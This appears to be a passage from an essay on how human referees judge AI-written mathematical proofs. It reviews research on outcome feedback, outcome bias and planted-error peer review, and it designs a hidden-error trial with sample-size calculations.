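The pattern was stronger when the AI also explained its answers, with the combination scoring −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Feedback may help people recognize when a convincing explanation is unreliable, which would be useful for judging proofs. But the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, so we can't conclude from the comparison that feedback caused the improvement.

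In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date, then revised each prediction after seeing an AI system's. Before moving on to the next case, a randomly chosen group also learned what the couple had decided.

Feedback made participants follow the AI more but improved their accuracy only modestly. Some moved their guesses past the AI's prediction, and others moved theirs away from it, especially after following advice that had turned out worse than their own first guess. A referee who saw one model's proof fail could overreact in the same way and reject the next proof too readily.

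Feedback may also improve one skill while weakening another. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reports an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente on diagnostic decisions. Participants practised with AI advice alone, with advice and a confidence level, or with feedback after each case, then worked without help.

| Practice with | Cases with a hidden criterion | Cases with known criteria | All 70 cases |
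|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 48.0% | 78.3% | 65% |
| Advice and confidence | 46.2% | 80.1% | 66% |
| Feedback | 55.7% | 74.2% | 66% |

The last column weights the 30 hidden-criterion cases and the 40 others by number. Feedback seems to have helped people discover a rule they hadn't been told, but they did worse on the rules they already knew. Graders who learn a model's habits from its failures might likewise get better at spotting those habits but less careful elsewhere.

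*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 medical reviewers and found no improvement in their reports from training, mentoring or feedback. The results varied widely, so a useful effect remains possible. The feedback was only the editor's rating of the review and did not tell reviewers which errors they had missed, so these trials are weak evidence about what reviewers would learn from a counterexample.

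Berger and colleagues note that people learn best when feedback is accurate and quick and when the task contains signs that predict the answer. Formal checks and planted errors can meet these conditions. A withdrawal five years after acceptance is too slow, since the referee may have forgotten why they accepted the proof.

### When the result changes how people see the reasoning

Knowing the result can also make people worse at judging how someone reached it. Outcome bias, which is distinct from the hindsight bias described earlier, is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome.

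In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known experiment on outcome bias with 692 participants. Participants read about a man with a heart condition whose operation would relieve his pain and probably add five years to his life, but carried an 8% risk of death. Some were told that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and each then rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3.

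When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The facts available beforehand were identical. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success.

A valid proof cannot have a false conclusion, so someone who rejects a proof because of a counterexample to its conclusion is right to do so. A failed operation, by contrast, may still have been sensible, because operations can fail through bad luck.

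Later knowledge could bias how people judge the steps of a proof. A referee who already knew that ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 in First Proof's second batch was right might have missed the flaw in its argument. A reader who knew that a proof had been withdrawn might distrust even its sound lemmas.

Hindsight bias could distort how people judge a referee who missed an error. Once somebody has pointed out a wrong sign on page 40, people may think any careful reader would have seen it. An organiser who thinks so may replace a good referee instead of providing a better way to check calculations. These risks are plausible, but the heart operation experiment did not test people on mathematics.

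### A trial with hidden errors

A direct comparison would need proofs that the organisers, but not the judges, know to be sound or flawed. The organisers could start with 200 sound proofs, preferably ones with a Lean version that follows the same argument, and plant one fatal error in each of 100 chosen at random. The errors should include missing cases, false lemmas and citations that do not support the step. The organisers would then seal the list of errors.

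*Keep calm and carry on* describes a precedent from medical journals, in which researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine. Because the researchers knew how many errors there were, they could calculate the detection rate, which was not possible in the forum studies.

In the proof trial, a separate team that has not seen the list would spend four weeks trying to formalise or use each proof, and would record what happened. This record is the real outcome. The simulated outcome is a language model's prediction of that record from the proof alone. The model must not see the list either, or its prediction would reveal the answer. The organisers would keep all the proofs private so that no false lemma enters the literature.

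They would then assign judges at random to these groups:

| Group | What the judges have when they give the verdict |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The proof |
| Second reading | The proof again after four weeks, with no new information |
| Simulated outcome | The proof and the model's predicted record |
| Real outcome | The proof and the team's record |
| Market | The proof and the current price of a share that pays $1 if the sealed list contains an error for it |

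The second-reading group would show how much of any improvement comes from extra time rather than from knowing the outcome. In the market, a final price above 50 cents would count as a rejection. Because the sealed list settles every bet, traders would bet on whether the proof is wrong rather than on whether someone will notice an error. The market and the other groups should have similar expertise, reading time and pay, or the trial would partly measure which group had more resources.

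Scoring the verdicts against the outcomes would be circular. Suppose the team finds 60 of the 100 planted errors and raises no false alarms. A judge who copies the team's record would match every outcome but would pass 40 wrong proofs. Against the sealed list, this judge's accuracy is (100 + 60)/200, or 80%.

Judges should also mark the step they think is wrong. Someone who knows that a proof failed can reject it without reading it, but has to read it to find the error. Each judge should see only one outcome for a given proof. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* notes that outcome bias shrinks when the same person judges both outcomes, so a trial that showed people both could underestimate it.

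Some judges will probably find real errors that nobody planted. Outside experts could rule on these without knowing which group reported them, and the organisers could then remove the affected proofs from every group.

Judges would be unusually alert if half the proofs were wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision of AI, warns that people struggle to stay attentive when watching for rare failures in mostly good work. A further trial with only 5% of proofs wrong would be more realistic but would need many more proofs.

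The test described above measures how judges revise their verdicts on the same proofs. To test whether judges learn from outcomes, the organisers would show them the outcomes for the proofs they had judged, then give everyone new proofs without outcomes. To test whether the verdicts improve training, they would train a separate copy of one model on each group's verdicts and count the errors in the proofs each copy writes. An improvement in the first test would not guarantee an improvement in either of the others.

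### How many verdicts the trial needs

Suppose immediate judges are right 80% of the time and the organisers want to detect a rise to 90%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

independent verdicts, or about 200. Comparing four other groups with the immediate one gives chance more opportunities to produce a false finding, and a simple correction for this raises the number to about 280.

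Verdicts are not independent if the same people or proofs recur. When each judge reads m proofs and the correctness of one judge's verdicts has correlation r, the organisers must multiply the number of verdicts they need by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten proofs per judge and a correlation of 0.05, 200 verdicts become 290. If ten judges read each proof and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 become 560. Using the same proofs in every group offsets some of this increase, because a hard proof lowers accuracy in every group.

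When 20 traders bet on one proof in a market, they produce one final price. To get 200 market verdicts, the organisers need 200 proofs, or fewer proofs with several separate markets on each.

At 200 verdicts per group, the four groups without a market need 800 verdicts. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus averaged about 15 verdicts a day, so 800 verdicts on competition proofs would take roughly 53 working days in total. First Proof's referees each reviewed three or four research proofs in two days. At that pace, the trial would need about 230 specialists for two days each. It would also have to pay the traders and the team that produces the real outcomes.
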